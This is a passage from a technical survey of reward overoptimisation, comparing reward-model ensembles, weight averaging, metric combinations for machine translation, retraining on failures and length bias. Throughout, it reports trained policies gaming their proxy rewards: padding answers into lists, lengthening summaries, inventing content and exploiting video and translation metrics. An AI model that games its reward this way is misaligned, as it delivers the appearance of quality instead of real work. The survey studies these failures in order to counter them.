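Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task. This gave 25 reward models per task and size, so they could compare ensembles that shared their pretraining with ensembles that did not. Pairwise training fixes only the difference between two answers' scores, so scores from different models can differ by an arbitrary constant for each prompt. To make the scores comparable, they added a term to the training loss that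 pulls the two scores in each preference pair towards a sum of zero.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores diverged on optimised outputs. In one experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters picked the best of 64 summaries. Its picks scored 2.21 points higher than unselected summaries when it scored them itself. The gain was 1.96 points when measured by models with the same pretraining, and 1.68 points when measured by models with different pretraining. Shared pretraining therefore led the models to overrate some of the same summaries.

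Varying the pretraining also improved the ensembles. When a larger reward model compared the selected summaries with unselected ones, those selected by a single model won 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for the mean of five models with shared pretraining and 90.0% for the mean of five with different pretraining. The rule for combining scores mattered less, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. The minimum did slightly better with small reward models on summaries, where noise may have been the bigger problem.

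Reinforcement learning optimised more strongly against the reward models. The table shows the larger model's average score for a dialogue assistant trained against the mean score of the smallest reward models (220 million parameters).

| KL weight | Single model | Five models, same pretraining | Five models, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
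| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Different pretraining let the policy move further before its score fell, but did not prevent the fall. These figures may be too favourable, because the evaluating model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimisation in the experiments where the judge was PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those data.

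They then looked for exploits that the ensembles had not prevented, and found five. The assistant came to write about 50% of its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries of online posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that can be wrong. Policies trained against the individual models showed the same tendencies. A variance penalty would not help much in these cases, since the models all give high scores.

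### How much an extra model adds

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse this limit mathematically. If each of J models has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two models have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² · ( 1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J )

The ensemble is then worth J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) models with independent errors.

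| Correlation between errors | Worth of 5 models | Worth of 10 models | Worth of infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Selection can use up this advantage quickly. Afrin and Shihab prove that if the errors have light tails, the expected overstatement of the best of K candidates is at most

√( 2v · log K )

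where v is the variance of the average error, apart from a constant that does not affect which candidate wins. Five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 reduce v to 0.6σ². They reach the same bound with 32 candidates as a single model does with 8.

Disagreement between the models reveals only the errors they do not share. If all the models overrate padded translations by 2 points, their scores are the same as they would be if padded translations really were 2 points better. Developers need outside evidence, such as human ratings, to tell these cases apart.

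Noise in that evidence can also make the models' errors look more correlated than they are. If a rater scores a translation too low, every model seems to have overrated it. If the true correlation were 0.2 and rater noise were as large as the models' own errors, the measured correlation would be 0.6. Afrin and Shihab's remedy is to calculate the errors twice, against two independent sources of ratings, and to use the covariance between the two sets.

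*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that training against the mean of n reward models approaches the result of training against the average of all the models that the same procedure could produce. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. That average is the ideal reward only if the models' errors cancel out. Otherwise, a larger ensemble approaches a biased reward more closely.

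### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of five models normally needs five times the memory and computation of one. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid this cost by merging the models before using them:

1. Start from one pretrained language model.
2. Fine-tune M reward models on the same preferences, with different data orders, learning rates and dropout rates. They can also start from different checkpoints of an earlier fine-tuning run.
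3. Average each weight across the M models, φ = (1/M) Σ φᵢ, and use the resulting single model as the reward.

Averaging the weights of these reward models works because they are fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, and their weights remain close enough that weights between theirs also give good models. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless network.

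Averaging the model weights gives similar but not identical results to averaging the scores. In Ramé and colleagues' simplified two-layer model, if a fraction p of the fine-tuning runs learn to use a feature of the text, averaging scores gives that feature a weight of p, while averaging model weights gives it p². A feature learned in 90% of runs has a weight of 0.81 and one learned in 20% has 0.04, so the second nearly disappears. This should remove quirks of single runs, such as memorised labelling mistakes. When the researchers flipped 25% of the training labels, the weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the flipped labels than the score-averaged one and was more accurate on new kinds of summaries.

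In reinforcement learning on summaries, a policy trained with WARM won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with the best single reward model. The same language model labelled the training data and judged the comparisons, so they could not reveal any bias in its labels. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the collapse without raising the peak. The researchers compared WARM with score averaging only for ensembles of two models, because larger ones needed too much computing power.

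WARM requires shared pretraining, which made the models in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments overrate the same outputs. In the formula, if every run learns to reward length, p and p² are both 1, so the exploit keeps its full weight.

### Cheaper variants and more varied panels

Several later methods are also designed to give the benefit of an ensemble with one model. Xue's *PIRA* averages each answer's scores under up to six differently worded instructions, and over up to 12 runs of the small final layer with random parts switched off. Repeating the final layer added about 7% to the running time, but using six instructions multiplied the computation by six. With both kinds of averaging, the gold score rose throughout training. In the accuracy tests, though, most of the improvement came from telling the model that its task was to score an answer. On one dataset this raised accuracy from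 64.3% to 73.0%, and all the averaging added only another 2.5 points.

*UMM-RM* (2025) instead merges the specialised parts of a reward model into a single model. It also describes earlier attempts to share most of the network between ensemble members. In those attempts, giving each member its own small set of added weights throughout the network worked better against reward hacking than giving each its own final layer.

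All these variants still depend on a single pretrained model. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment in which four evaluators from different families (Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral) judged a Qwen model's solutions to school mathematics problems. The reward was the average log-probability they gave to the answer "Yes". Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward continued to rise.

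This is strong evidence that different developers and pretraining data are not enough, because mathematics answers can be checked exactly. Using the mean is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because log-probabilities have no lower limit, and an evaluator that gave "Yes" a probability of 1% would have lowered the average a lot. The policy probably found wrong solutions that most or all of the evaluators accepted.

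### Choosing translations with several metrics

In translation, pairing BLEURT with COMET was enough to stop Yan and colleagues' model from producing hotel reviews, but nobody rated its output. Better evidence comes from Kovacs and colleagues, whose raters found fewer errors when several metrics chose the translations than when one did. The researchers' main rule avoids the problem of different scales by using ranks. Each metric ranks the 128 candidates from 0 (best) to 127, and the system outputs the candidate with the lowest average rank:

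ŷ = argmin (1/M) Σ rankₘ(y)

When ranks are averaged, a metric that greatly overrates a candidate can still only rank it first. If one of ten metrics ranks an exploit at 0, the top rank, and the other nine rank it at 60, its average rank is 54, and it will almost certainly lose. Using each candidate's worst rank instead of its average would correspond to the minimum rule.

The combination that raters liked best contained every metric whose licence permits commercial use, including MetricX, COMET-22, BLEURT and word-overlap metrics such as chrF. It was the best system in five of the six language pairs, all but English–Hindi. Some metrics used alone produced significantly worse translations than greedy decoding, as MetricX did for Chinese–English.

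In one Chinese sentence from the evaluation, a seller replies that an order has not shipped yet and can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and xCOMET-XXL both selected a fluent translation that says the seller does not have the item in stock. The rater penalised it 10 points for accuracy. CometKiwi and COMET-22 scored that translation lower than the greedy one. The combination chose a translation with the right meaning and two minor fluency errors, so it avoided the exploit but did no better than greedy decoding, which made one minor fluency error.

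The best combination included word-overlap metrics, so it was partly a heuristic countermeasure. But combinations of neural metrics alone scored higher on word overlap than any single neural metric, which means some of the neural metrics' biases must have cancelled out.

Adding a closely related metric seems to help less than the broad combination. On Chinese–English manuals, the average error score was 1.70 with greedy decoding, 2.60 with MetricX, 2.76 with two versions of MetricX in sequence, and 1.58 with the broad combination. The order was similar for user reviews, except that adding the second version of MetricX reduced errors. On news, the broad combination did no better than MetricX alone. The samples were small, and each translation had only one rater.

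The experiment provides little evidence about training, where a policy can keep changing until it produces exploits that ten metrics all overrate. Few of the 128 candidates from an unmodified model are likely to be such exploits. In the 2025 competition, Shy ranked much higher in the automatic ranking than in the human one, even though its training combined two learned rewards.

### The five rewards behind TranslateGemma

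Google trained its open TranslateGemma models with a broader set of rewards. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026) lists five:

- **MetricX-24-XXL**, used without a reference, with its error score subtracted from 5.
- **AutoMQM**, a Gemma 3 model fine-tuned on MQM ratings, which marks the errors in a translation and their severity.
- **chrF**, measured against machine-made references and multiplied by two.
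- **A naturalness judge**, which marks passages that do not sound like a native speaker's writing.
- **A general reward model**, which covers other abilities such as reasoning and following instructions.

MetricX gives the whole translation one score, and every token receives that score. AutoMQM and the naturalness judge mark particular words, so a mistranslated verb lowers the reward for that verb only. Training converts the rewards into advantages, adds them and standardises the sum across the batch. This works like a weighted mean, so a very high reward from one model can outweigh low rewards from the others.

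The rewards are less independent than they appear. MetricX and AutoMQM were both trained on MQM ratings. The naturalness judge is the model that reinforcement learning starts from, with a prompt added. Even chrF is linked to MetricX, because its references are Gemini translations selected using MetricX from 128 samples for each source. A translation that resembles those MetricX scores highly therefore also scores well on chrF.

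Professional translators compared the 27-billion-parameter TranslateGemma with the original Gemma 3 of the same size in ten language pairs. TranslateGemma had fewer errors in seven, including a drop from 4.7 to 3.1 on English–Marathi. The models were about level in the two pairs with German as the target. Japanese–English got worse, from 11.6 to 13.4, because of mistranslated names, although other kinds of error became less common. Names are a known weakness of learned metrics, so the rewards may all have missed these errors. The earlier supervised training could also be responsible, since MetricX had selected much of its data too.

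These ratings are good evidence for the procedure as a whole, but they do not show what combining the rewards contributed. The report includes no model trained on MetricX alone, no version with one reward removed and no ratings from before reinforcement learning. The automatic results add little on this point, because the average MetricX error fell from 4.04 to 3.09 but MetricX was one of the rewards.

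### The models must fail on different outputs

The RAFT calculation shows how much this condition matters. Suppose that 1% of a policy's outputs are exploits that model A overrates, and that developers add models B and C and use the lowest of the three scores. If B and C each independently overrate one in ten of those exploits, all three models overrate only one in 100 of them. With eight candidates per sentence, the collapse comes about 2.2 rounds later than with A alone. If B and C instead overrate the same half of the exploits, the delay is only a third of a round.

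For translation, the known failures suggest combining MetricX with CometKiwi rather than with xCOMET. MetricX and xCOMET both overrate translations that contain a copy of themselves, while CometKiwi probably does not. None of the three takes the requested language as an input, so a combination of them would still need a separate language check.

Developers can test a combination before training if people rate a sample of the starting model's translations. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that training against a reward r with KL weight β changes true quality r* by

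Cov( r*, e^(r/β) / E[e^(r/β)] )

when the optimisation is perfect, with the covariance and the expectation taken over the starting model's outputs. The same ratings can therefore serve to compare many combinations. The estimate becomes less reliable as β falls, because a few high-scoring outputs then dominate it, and it cannot account for exploits missing from the sample. To find those, developers could train a policy against one model and check whether the others also overrate its worst outputs.

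### Costs in memory and computation

Coste and colleagues consider ensembles to need relatively little compute to build, because each member is a fine-tuned copy of an existing model. Giving each member different pretraining takes far more compute if developers have to do the pretraining themselves. Translation has an advantage because published metrics already use different pretrained models.

An ensemble adds scoring work in every training round. A RAFT round with 1,024 sentences and eight candidates per sentence requires 8,192 scores with one reward model and 40,960 with five. All five must also fit in memory, or the developers must load them in turn. With the same resources, they could often use one larger reward model instead, which also delays overoptimisation. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles still helped when the proxy reward models were larger, so developers can combine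 the two measures.

MBR decoding requires even more computation. With 128 candidates, each reference-based metric requires 16,384 comparisons per sentence. Kovacs and colleagues reduced this by first using QE metrics to select the best 32 candidates. If those also serve as one another's references, each metric requires 1,024 comparisons, so ten metrics together require fewer than one did before.

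## Retraining the reward model on its own failures

An ensemble of reward models cannot prevent an exploit if all its members overrate the same bad output. Developers can instead collect examples of that output, give them low scores and train the reward model on them. They can do this once, before training the policy, or repeatedly as new exploits appear.

### Adding known failures to MetricX's training data

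WMT's human ratings include few of the very worst translations, because the competing systems seldom produce them. Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) made their own for *MetricX-24* by damaging existing translations in 49 language pairs. They assigned the scores themselves, on the MQM scale from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). They gave 25 to empty outputs, strings of random words, and fluent but unrelated sentences. They gave translations with the end cut off between 5 and 25, depending on how much was missing.

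They then damaged translations from a later competition in the same ways and counted how often the metric scored the undamaged version higher. The table gives the results when MetricX-24 scores translations without a reference. The columns show what the researchers added to the MQM ratings in the second stage of training.

| Damage | Nothing added | More DA ratings | Synthetic examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
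| Empty output | 69.9% | 66.1% | 93.6% | 93.7% |
| Random words | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Fluent but unrelated | 82.4% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Cut short | 81.3% | 93.5% | 96.5% | 97.3% |
| Translation given twice | 63.0% | 97.9% | 84.4% | 98.1% |
| Final punctuation missing | 77.8% | 73.9% | 69.3% | 69.3% |

The synthetic examples worked well for empty outputs, a problem that extra human ratings did not fix. Very few were needed, since at the mixing rate of 1 to 5,000 the second stage would have included only about 400 examples of each kind. Agreement with professional raters on single segments changed by less than 0.6 points in either direction, so the repair barely affected how well the metric scored ordinary translations.

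However, the metric got worse at detecting missing punctuation. Juraska and colleagues had made the training examples for this error by removing the last punctuation mark from human references and giving each a score of 1, which is nearly perfect. They suspect that some references were poor, in which case the examples taught the metric to overrate them.

The test probably overstates the improvement, because the researchers damaged the test translations in the same way as the training ones. It also checks only which version scores better, so a doubled translation can pass even if its score is still far too good. Liu and colleagues later found a doubled translation that MetricX-24 scored far too well, with a short label between the two copies instead of the space used in the test.

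None of the synthetic examples were translations into the wrong language. MetricX-25 keeps the synthetic data and adds the names of the source and target languages to the input. Juraska and colleagues added the names mainly to help the metric assess dialects and text that should stay untranslated. In principle, the metric can also detect that a Ukrainian translation should have been Russian. But if nearly all its training examples are in the requested language, training does little to teach it that a mismatch is bad. An obvious addition would be translations deliberately paired with the wrong language name and given a score of 25.

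### Making artificial errors resemble real ones

A missing sentence is easy to fake, but a plausible mistranslation is harder. Some earlier methods replaced random parts of a reference, which made the text less fluent. Others asked GPT-4 to write errors, which were fluent but unlike those of a translation system. Geng, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Distribution Shift in Synthetic Data for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, developed a method called DCSQE to produce more realistic ones:

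1. A translation model, the generator, translates a source sentence that already has a human reference. It keeps the reference's words where it finds them likely enough and otherwise uses its own.
2. A program aligns the result with the reference and marks the words that differ.
3. A second translation model, the annotator, estimates the probability of each marked word. An improbable word counts as a minor, major or critical error, and a probable one as an acceptable alternative.
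4. A grammatical analysis extends each error to the shortest complete phrase, as human annotators tend to do.

With n words in the translation, the score is

s = 1 − (minor errors + 5 · major errors + 10 · critical errors) / n

In one example, a man decided to act without anyone's consent in the reference, but "with his consent" in the synthetic translation. The translation is fluent and shares most of its words with the reference, but the meaning has changed.

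Geng and colleagues trained QE models on 500,000 such examples per language pair. On English–German, the model trained without any human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.358 with professional ratings, compared with 0.241 for the random-replacement method. Further training on human ratings raised the correlation to 0.432, compared with 0.405 for a version of CometKiwi with about seven times as many parameters.

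The annotator had to be a different model from the generator. When a model annotated its own translations, it marked only 1.6% of words as errors, and the resulting QE model's correlation was 0.259. When a model trained on more data annotated the same generator's output, it marked 19.2% of words as errors, and the correlation was 0.358. A translation model assigns high probability to its own mistakes, so it tends not to mark them as errors.

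The generator also had to be neither too good nor too bad, because a strong one made almost no errors to learn from and a weak one made errors unlike those of current systems. For the same reason, DCSQE may be of limited help to a reward model. Its errors resemble those of ordinary translation models, and Geng and colleagues measured agreement with ratings of ordinary translations, but a policy under optimisation may produce quite different errors. Developers could use the policy as the generator, but they would need new examples whenever the policy changed, and a human reference for each source sentence.

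### A repaired video metric and the attacks on it

Netflix's video quality metric, VMAF, has a longer history of attacks and repairs than any translation metric. VMAF compares a processed video with the original, computes several measures of motion and lost detail, and combines them using a regression trained on viewers' ratings. Netflix designed it to measure damage from compression and rescaling, but video engineers soon found that sharpening a picture or raising its contrast increased the score.

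Li (2020), in the Netflix memo *On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, traced the cause to two of the measures. One of them estimates a gain g for each small area of the picture, describing how strongly its detail stands out compared with the original. Compression blurs detail, so g is normally below 1. Multiplying the contrast by 1.5 raises g to 1.5, and the measure then exceeds its value for a perfect copy. The regression turns this into a higher quality score, although too much contrast makes a picture look worse.

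Netflix's revised version, VMAF NEG (for "no enhancement gain"), replaces the gain with

g′ = min(g, 1)

and limits the other measure in a similar way. The table shows Li's results for one frame of a test video. Scores can exceed 100 here because he switched off the usual upper limit.

| Version of the frame | VMAF | VMAF NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
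| Contrast raised by histogram equalisation | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Compressed normally | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Compressed with the encoder's VMAF setting | 104.8 | 87.7 |

The last two rows show why Netflix needed the change. The encoder's developers had added a setting that optimised for VMAF, and it scored higher than normal compression on VMAF but lower on VMAF NEG. On two sets of compressed videos, VMAF NEG agreed with viewers about as well as VMAF did. Its drawback is that it gives no credit for moderate sharpening, which can please viewers.

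VMAF NEG is a structural countermeasure because it changes how the metric computes its score, but the change is a hand-written rule against a known exploit. Within a year, Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues (2021), in *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*, had found a way around it. They tuned combinations of ordinary filters and raised VMAF by up to 218.8%. The best combination for VMAF NEG, which adjusted the brightness curve and sharpened the picture, raised that score by only 5.9% on average and 23.6% at most, so the repair had made the metric much harder to fool. In a comparison of versions of six videos, 114 people ranked this combination last, although the researchers had tuned the filters for the original VMAF.

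Training a neural network against VMAF NEG does far more damage than filtering. In *On Optimizing Image Codecs for VMAF NEG* (2026), Fingscheidt, Karabutov and colleagues fine-tuned three neural image codecs, which compress and restore pictures. When they trained one codec's decoder on VMAF NEG alone, the score for brightness rose from 79.8 to 85.1. But the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a fixed formula based on the squared difference between pixels, fell from 31.6 to 13.9 decibels, which means the squared error grew roughly 60 times as large. Horizontal lines covered the restored pictures, and the other two decoders added faint checkerboard patterns.

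Fingscheidt and colleagues solved the problem without changing the metric, by adding two fixed formulas for picture similarity to the training objective, each with a weight of 10%. VMAF NEG still rose, to 81.8, and PSNR stayed at 31.1. The result resembles that of adding BLEU to CometKiwi, where a formula too crude to trust on its own prevented overoptimisation of a learned metric.

Netflix has continued to repair the metric, and Bampis, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced a new version in *VMAF v1*. According to thenote.app's summary of the paper, the limit on enhancement is now on by default, and the metric has new components for visible colour bands and other artefacts. Each new component covers one kind of flaw that someone had to identify first.

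### RIVAL: updating the reward model as the policy changes

A policy in training produces new failures all the time, so developers can use it to find them. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *RIVAL*, tried this at the Chinese video platform Bilibili after an ordinary reward model had failed. They wanted to improve Chinese–English subtitles for informal videos and had no human translations. GPT-4o's translations served as the good examples, and those of the small model they wanted to improve, Qwen2.5-7B, served as the bad ones. For a source x with a strong translation yₛ and a weak one y_w, the reward model r learned to minimise

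−log σ( r(x, yₛ) − r(x, y_w) )

which pushes the strong translation's score above the weak one's. It put the pair in the right order 99.5% of the time.

GRPO training against this model failed anyway. The reward rose steadily and the length of the translations looked normal, but the policy translated worse than one fine-tuned directly on GPT-4o's output. Some high-scoring translations contained content that was not in the source. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the policy's changing outputs, and the reward model's high accuracy to the uniformity of their data. The accuracy test only required the reward model to tell two particular systems apart, which it could have done almost perfectly from GPT-4o's style without learning to recognise invented sentences.

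Their method, RIVAL, borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces outputs and another learns to tell them from real ones. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy translates a set of source sentences.
2. The researchers pair each translation with the strong one and discard pairs that are nearly the same.
3. The reward model learns to score the strong translations higher, using these pairs and some from earlier rounds.
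4. The policy trains against the updated reward model with GRPO.

The table gives the subtitle results. GPT-4o rated accuracy, completeness, coherence and style from 1 to 4, and the second column averages those ratings. Round 0 uses the initial reward model.

| Model | GPT-4o's rating | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.13 | 64.03 |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-4o's translations | 3.46 | 65.89 |
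| RIVAL, round 0 | 3.26 | 65.22 |
| RIVAL, round 1 | 3.68 | 66.27 |
| RIVAL, round 2 | 3.53 | 66.49 |

The first update to the reward model greatly improved the policy, which then outperformed ordinary fine-tuning. The second update made the policy worse, with its rating falling from 3.68 to 3.53 and the accuracy component from 3.28 to 3.06. The CometKiwi score rose slightly in the same round, so anyone relying on it would have missed the decline.

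GPT-4o wrote the strong translations and had them as references while grading, so it is not an independent judge here. It gave its own translations an average of 4.00 out of 4. A higher rating may therefore partly reflect that the policy had come to write like GPT-4o. Three volunteers also rated translations, and their scores were broadly consistent with GPT-4o's.

### A second output that predicts BLEU

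Li and colleagues thought that the reward model's preferences alone left the policy too much freedom. They added a second output, or head, to the reward model that predicts a translation's BLEU score against the strong translation without taking the strong translation as input. The training loss adds the absolute error of this prediction to the ranking loss. Using squared error instead gave an average prediction error of 0.93, compared with 0.19 for absolute error, on a scale where a perfect BLEU score is 1.

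They tested the new head on WMT translations between Chinese and English. The table shows one of those directions and English–German, which was not part of the training.

| Model | English–Chinese, BLEU | English–Chinese, CometKiwi | English–German, BLEU | English–German, CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.50 | 65.41 | 27.23 | 71.53 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.77 | 71.39 | 22.16 | 67.88 |
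| Ranking only, round 0 | 33.34 | 69.64 | 25.15 | 71.48 |
| Ranking only, round 1 | 31.74 | 70.83 | 24.71 | 70.93 |
| Ranking only, round 2 | 30.14 | 71.91 | 23.96 | 69.81 |
| With BLEU head, round 0 | 34.76 | 69.12 | 26.44 | 71.50 |
| With BLEU head, round 1 | 38.62 | 69.72 | 25.70 | 69.93 |
| With BLEU head, round 2 | 39.39 | 72.60 | 25.25 | 68.74 |

Without the BLEU head, BLEU on English–Chinese rose in round 0, then fell in both later rounds and ended below its starting point, while CometKiwi kept rising. With the head, both scores rose in every round. This is good evidence that the head kept the policy's wording closer to the references. It does not show that the head would have prevented the drop on subtitles, because Li and colleagues did not report results for that combination.

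On English–Chinese, RIVAL beat supervised fine-tuning by only 0.6 BLEU points and 1.2 CometKiwi points. Its clearer advantage was that it harmed translation in other language pairs less. Even so, English–German lost 2.0 BLEU points and 2.8 CometKiwi points over the three rounds, and German–English lost 1.6 and 2.0. These losses contradict Li and colleagues' claim that their method does not compromise performance outside the training domain. They had set the weight of the KL penalty to zero, and a positive weight might have limited the losses.

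A predicted BLEU score is also less reliable than a real one, because the network that predicts it may overrate text that shares almost no words with the reference. The strong translation always has a BLEU score of 1 against itself, so this head can also partly succeed by recognising the strong translator's style.

### Why repeated updates can go in circles

The ranking loss explains some of this instability. Suppose the reward model has unlimited data and learns perfectly. With S(y | x) for the probability that the strong translator writes y, and p(y | x) for the policy's, its score becomes

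r*(x, y) = log( S(y | x) / p(y | x) ) + a constant for each source

To see why, take a pair of outputs a and b, one from each translator. The odds that a came from the strong translator are S(a)p(b) to S(b)p(a), and the difference between the two scores must equal the logarithm of those odds.

An ideal RIVAL reward model therefore measures how much more typical a translation is of the strong translator than of the current policy. This works very well against exploits that are common in the policy's translations. If 40% of them contain invented details, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, the score for invented details is log(0.01/0.40), or −3.7. But if the policy's rate then falls to 0.1%, a reward model trained with only the new outputs as weak examples would score invented details at log(0.01/0.001), or +2.3, and the exploit could return. Keeping old examples prevents this. If half the weak translations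 came from the earlier round, the score would still be −3.0.

Li and colleagues reuse earlier outputs, though perhaps not enough of them. Real reward models also start each round from their previous weights and learn imperfectly, so they would not forget an exploit as completely as the formula implies.

The formula also implies a limit on how good the policy can become. Every pair trains the reward model to prefer the strong translation, even when the policy's is better, so a good translation that GPT-4o would seldom write gets a low score. If the policy matched GPT-4o exactly, all translations of a source would score the same, leaving the policy nothing to learn from. Li and colleagues suggest that more rounds might take the policy past its strong translator, but the ranking loss gives little reason to expect that. It could happen by luck or through the BLEU head, though that head depends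 on the same strong translations.

### R2M: adapting a small part of the reward model

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) say in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* that retraining the whole reward model after each policy update would require too many resources. Their method, R2M, updates only a small part of the reward model and needs no new labels. It gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the vectors that a language model computes for each token before choosing the next one. They found that responses with similar hidden states tended to receive similar rewards, and that the hidden states of good and bad responses differed more in the deeper layers.

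An added attention layer extracts information from these vectors and produces a summary of the response, Ĥ. The reward model combines it with its own summary, H:

H_final = (1 − ω) · Ĥ + ω · H

The weight ω starts at 1, so the reward model initially behaves as it did before. ω then falls towards a set minimum. After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest-scoring response to each prompt, treated as the better answer, with the lowest-scoring one. It trains the attention layer and the final scoring layer on these pairs and keeps the rest of the reward model frozen.

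Huang and colleagues tested R2M on conversation and on summaries of online posts, but not on translation. The table shows GRPO results. The conversation figures are length-adjusted win rates for Llama-3-8B on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the responses.

| Reward model | Conversation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Fixed | 29.5% | 75.2% |
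| Trained further on preference data beforehand | 31.5% | 66.3% |
| Only the scoring layer updated during training | 32.0% | 67.0% |
| Hidden states added, nothing updated | 25.6% | 51.1% |
| R2M | 35.6% | 81.0% |

R2M performed best on both tasks. The hidden states mattered, because replacing them with random noise in a similar conversation run cut the win rate from 34.5% to 25.4%. R2M also moved the policy further from its starting point than ordinary training did, yet produced a better policy. The other ways of updating the reward model improved results on conversation but worsened them on summaries.

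R2M's weakness is that its labels depend on the reward model's own scores. If the reward model already gives an exploit the highest score in its group, R2M labels the exploit as the better answer and trains the reward model to prefer it more strongly. Geng and colleagues' annotators had the same problem when they judged their own translations. An additional term in R2M's loss could make the problem worse because it rewards low entropy in the standardised scores, which favours scoring one response far above the rest, whether or not that response is better.

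Some evidence suggests that R2M learned more than the scores it already gave. Its accuracy on separate preference data rose from 69.2% to 78.6% during the Llama run, compared with 72.3% for the fixed reward model. However, those data contain ordinary responses, and the 99.5% accuracy in the RIVAL experiment is a reason not to rely on such tests. A more direct test would take a known exploit that the reward model overrates and check whether R2M lowers or raises the exploit's score.

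### Who supplies the labels, and what they cost

Repeatedly retraining the reward model requires a source of judgement more reliable than the model itself. RIVAL used GPT-4o, which was much stronger than the 7-billion-parameter policy. The developers of the best translation systems have no stronger translator to copy, and for many small languages no system is good enough to copy.

Human raters are the alternative. At the 96 seconds per segment that WMT's English–Chinese raters needed, 10,000 new ratings would take about 267 hours. Three such rounds in each of six language pairs would take 4,800 hours. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Sindhujan, Koushik and colleagues, 2026) describes a less laborious way to get more information from each rating. Annotators scored English–Malayalam translations from 0 to 100 and added a short remark, without marking every error. One translation left out that a rise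 in train fares applied only to air-conditioned and first-class travel, and two of the three annotators named the missing phrase. Such a remark can identify a new exploit that a low score alone would not reveal.

Training also takes a lot of computing power. Each MetricX-24 training run used 256 of Google's TPU chips. RIVAL's reward model had 72 billion parameters, ten times as many as the policy, and Li and colleagues trained it on 64 processors, compared with eight for the policy. A single large reward model trained on more varied data might have achieved some of the gain in one round, but they did not compare RIVAL with one.

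Raters also have to see an exploit before they can label it. In the earlier RAFT calculation, an exploit that started in one of every 10,000 outputs reached 5% of outputs after three rounds and 34% after four. A team that rates 1,000 random outputs per round would expect to see it about once in the first round, six times in the second and 50 times in the third. Retraining after the third round could still be early enough, but retraining only every four rounds would be too late. Raters would probably find the exploit sooner if the team gave them the highest-scoring outputs instead of a random sample.

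### Is this only patching?

VMAF NEG's limit on enhancement was clearly a patch. It reduced the score gains from one family of exploits, but training against the new version produced pictures covered in lines. MetricX's synthetic examples also look like a patch, since Juraska and colleagues designed them around kinds of damage they already knew the metric missed.

But training data, unlike a rule, can improve the model's treatment of failures that nobody included. MetricX-24 provides a small test of this. Its developers left doubled translations out of the synthetic data, yet training on the other kinds of damage raised the metric's accuracy on them from 63.0% to 84.4%, and ordinary DA ratings raised it to 97.9%. The metric had apparently learned something more general about bad translations, but it still gave a high score to a doubled translation with a label in the middle.

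Developers could test whether retraining helps with new kinds of failure by leaving out one kind at a time, training the reward model on the rest and checking whether it catches the missing kind. If it does, it may also catch the next unknown exploit. If it does not, each retraining fixes only the kinds of failure it covers, and the policy will probably find a similar exploit.

Repeatedly retraining the reward model corrects exploits sooner after they appear, because the policy supplies the examples. It still corrects them only after training has made them common enough to notice, and only if the labeller recognises them as bad.

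Retraining can also undo an earlier fix, as the calculation for invented details shows, whereas a language check or length limit works the same way in every round. Developers therefore have good reason to keep a simple rule after retraining if it detects a failure reliably. They can then use the scarce human ratings for errors that no rule covers, such as a changed negation or an invented clause of normal length.

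## Length bias: a penalty compared with a redesigned reward model

Length bias is a convenient test case for comparing a simple penalty with a redesigned reward model, because a program can measure length exactly and both remedies are easy to build. The direct comparisons come from research on chat assistants, whose reward models tend to overrate long answers.

### Why chat reward models favour long answers

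In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three sets of preferences: human judgements of answers to open questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack), and machine-generated preferences about conversations (RLCD). They then trained Llama-7B against each reward model with PPO. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and measured how much the reward rose within each group.

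The table gives the results. The win rates show how often a panel of language-model judges preferred the trained model to the starting one.

| Data | Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | Average length before and after, in tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length as the only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
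| Stack | 59.6% | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

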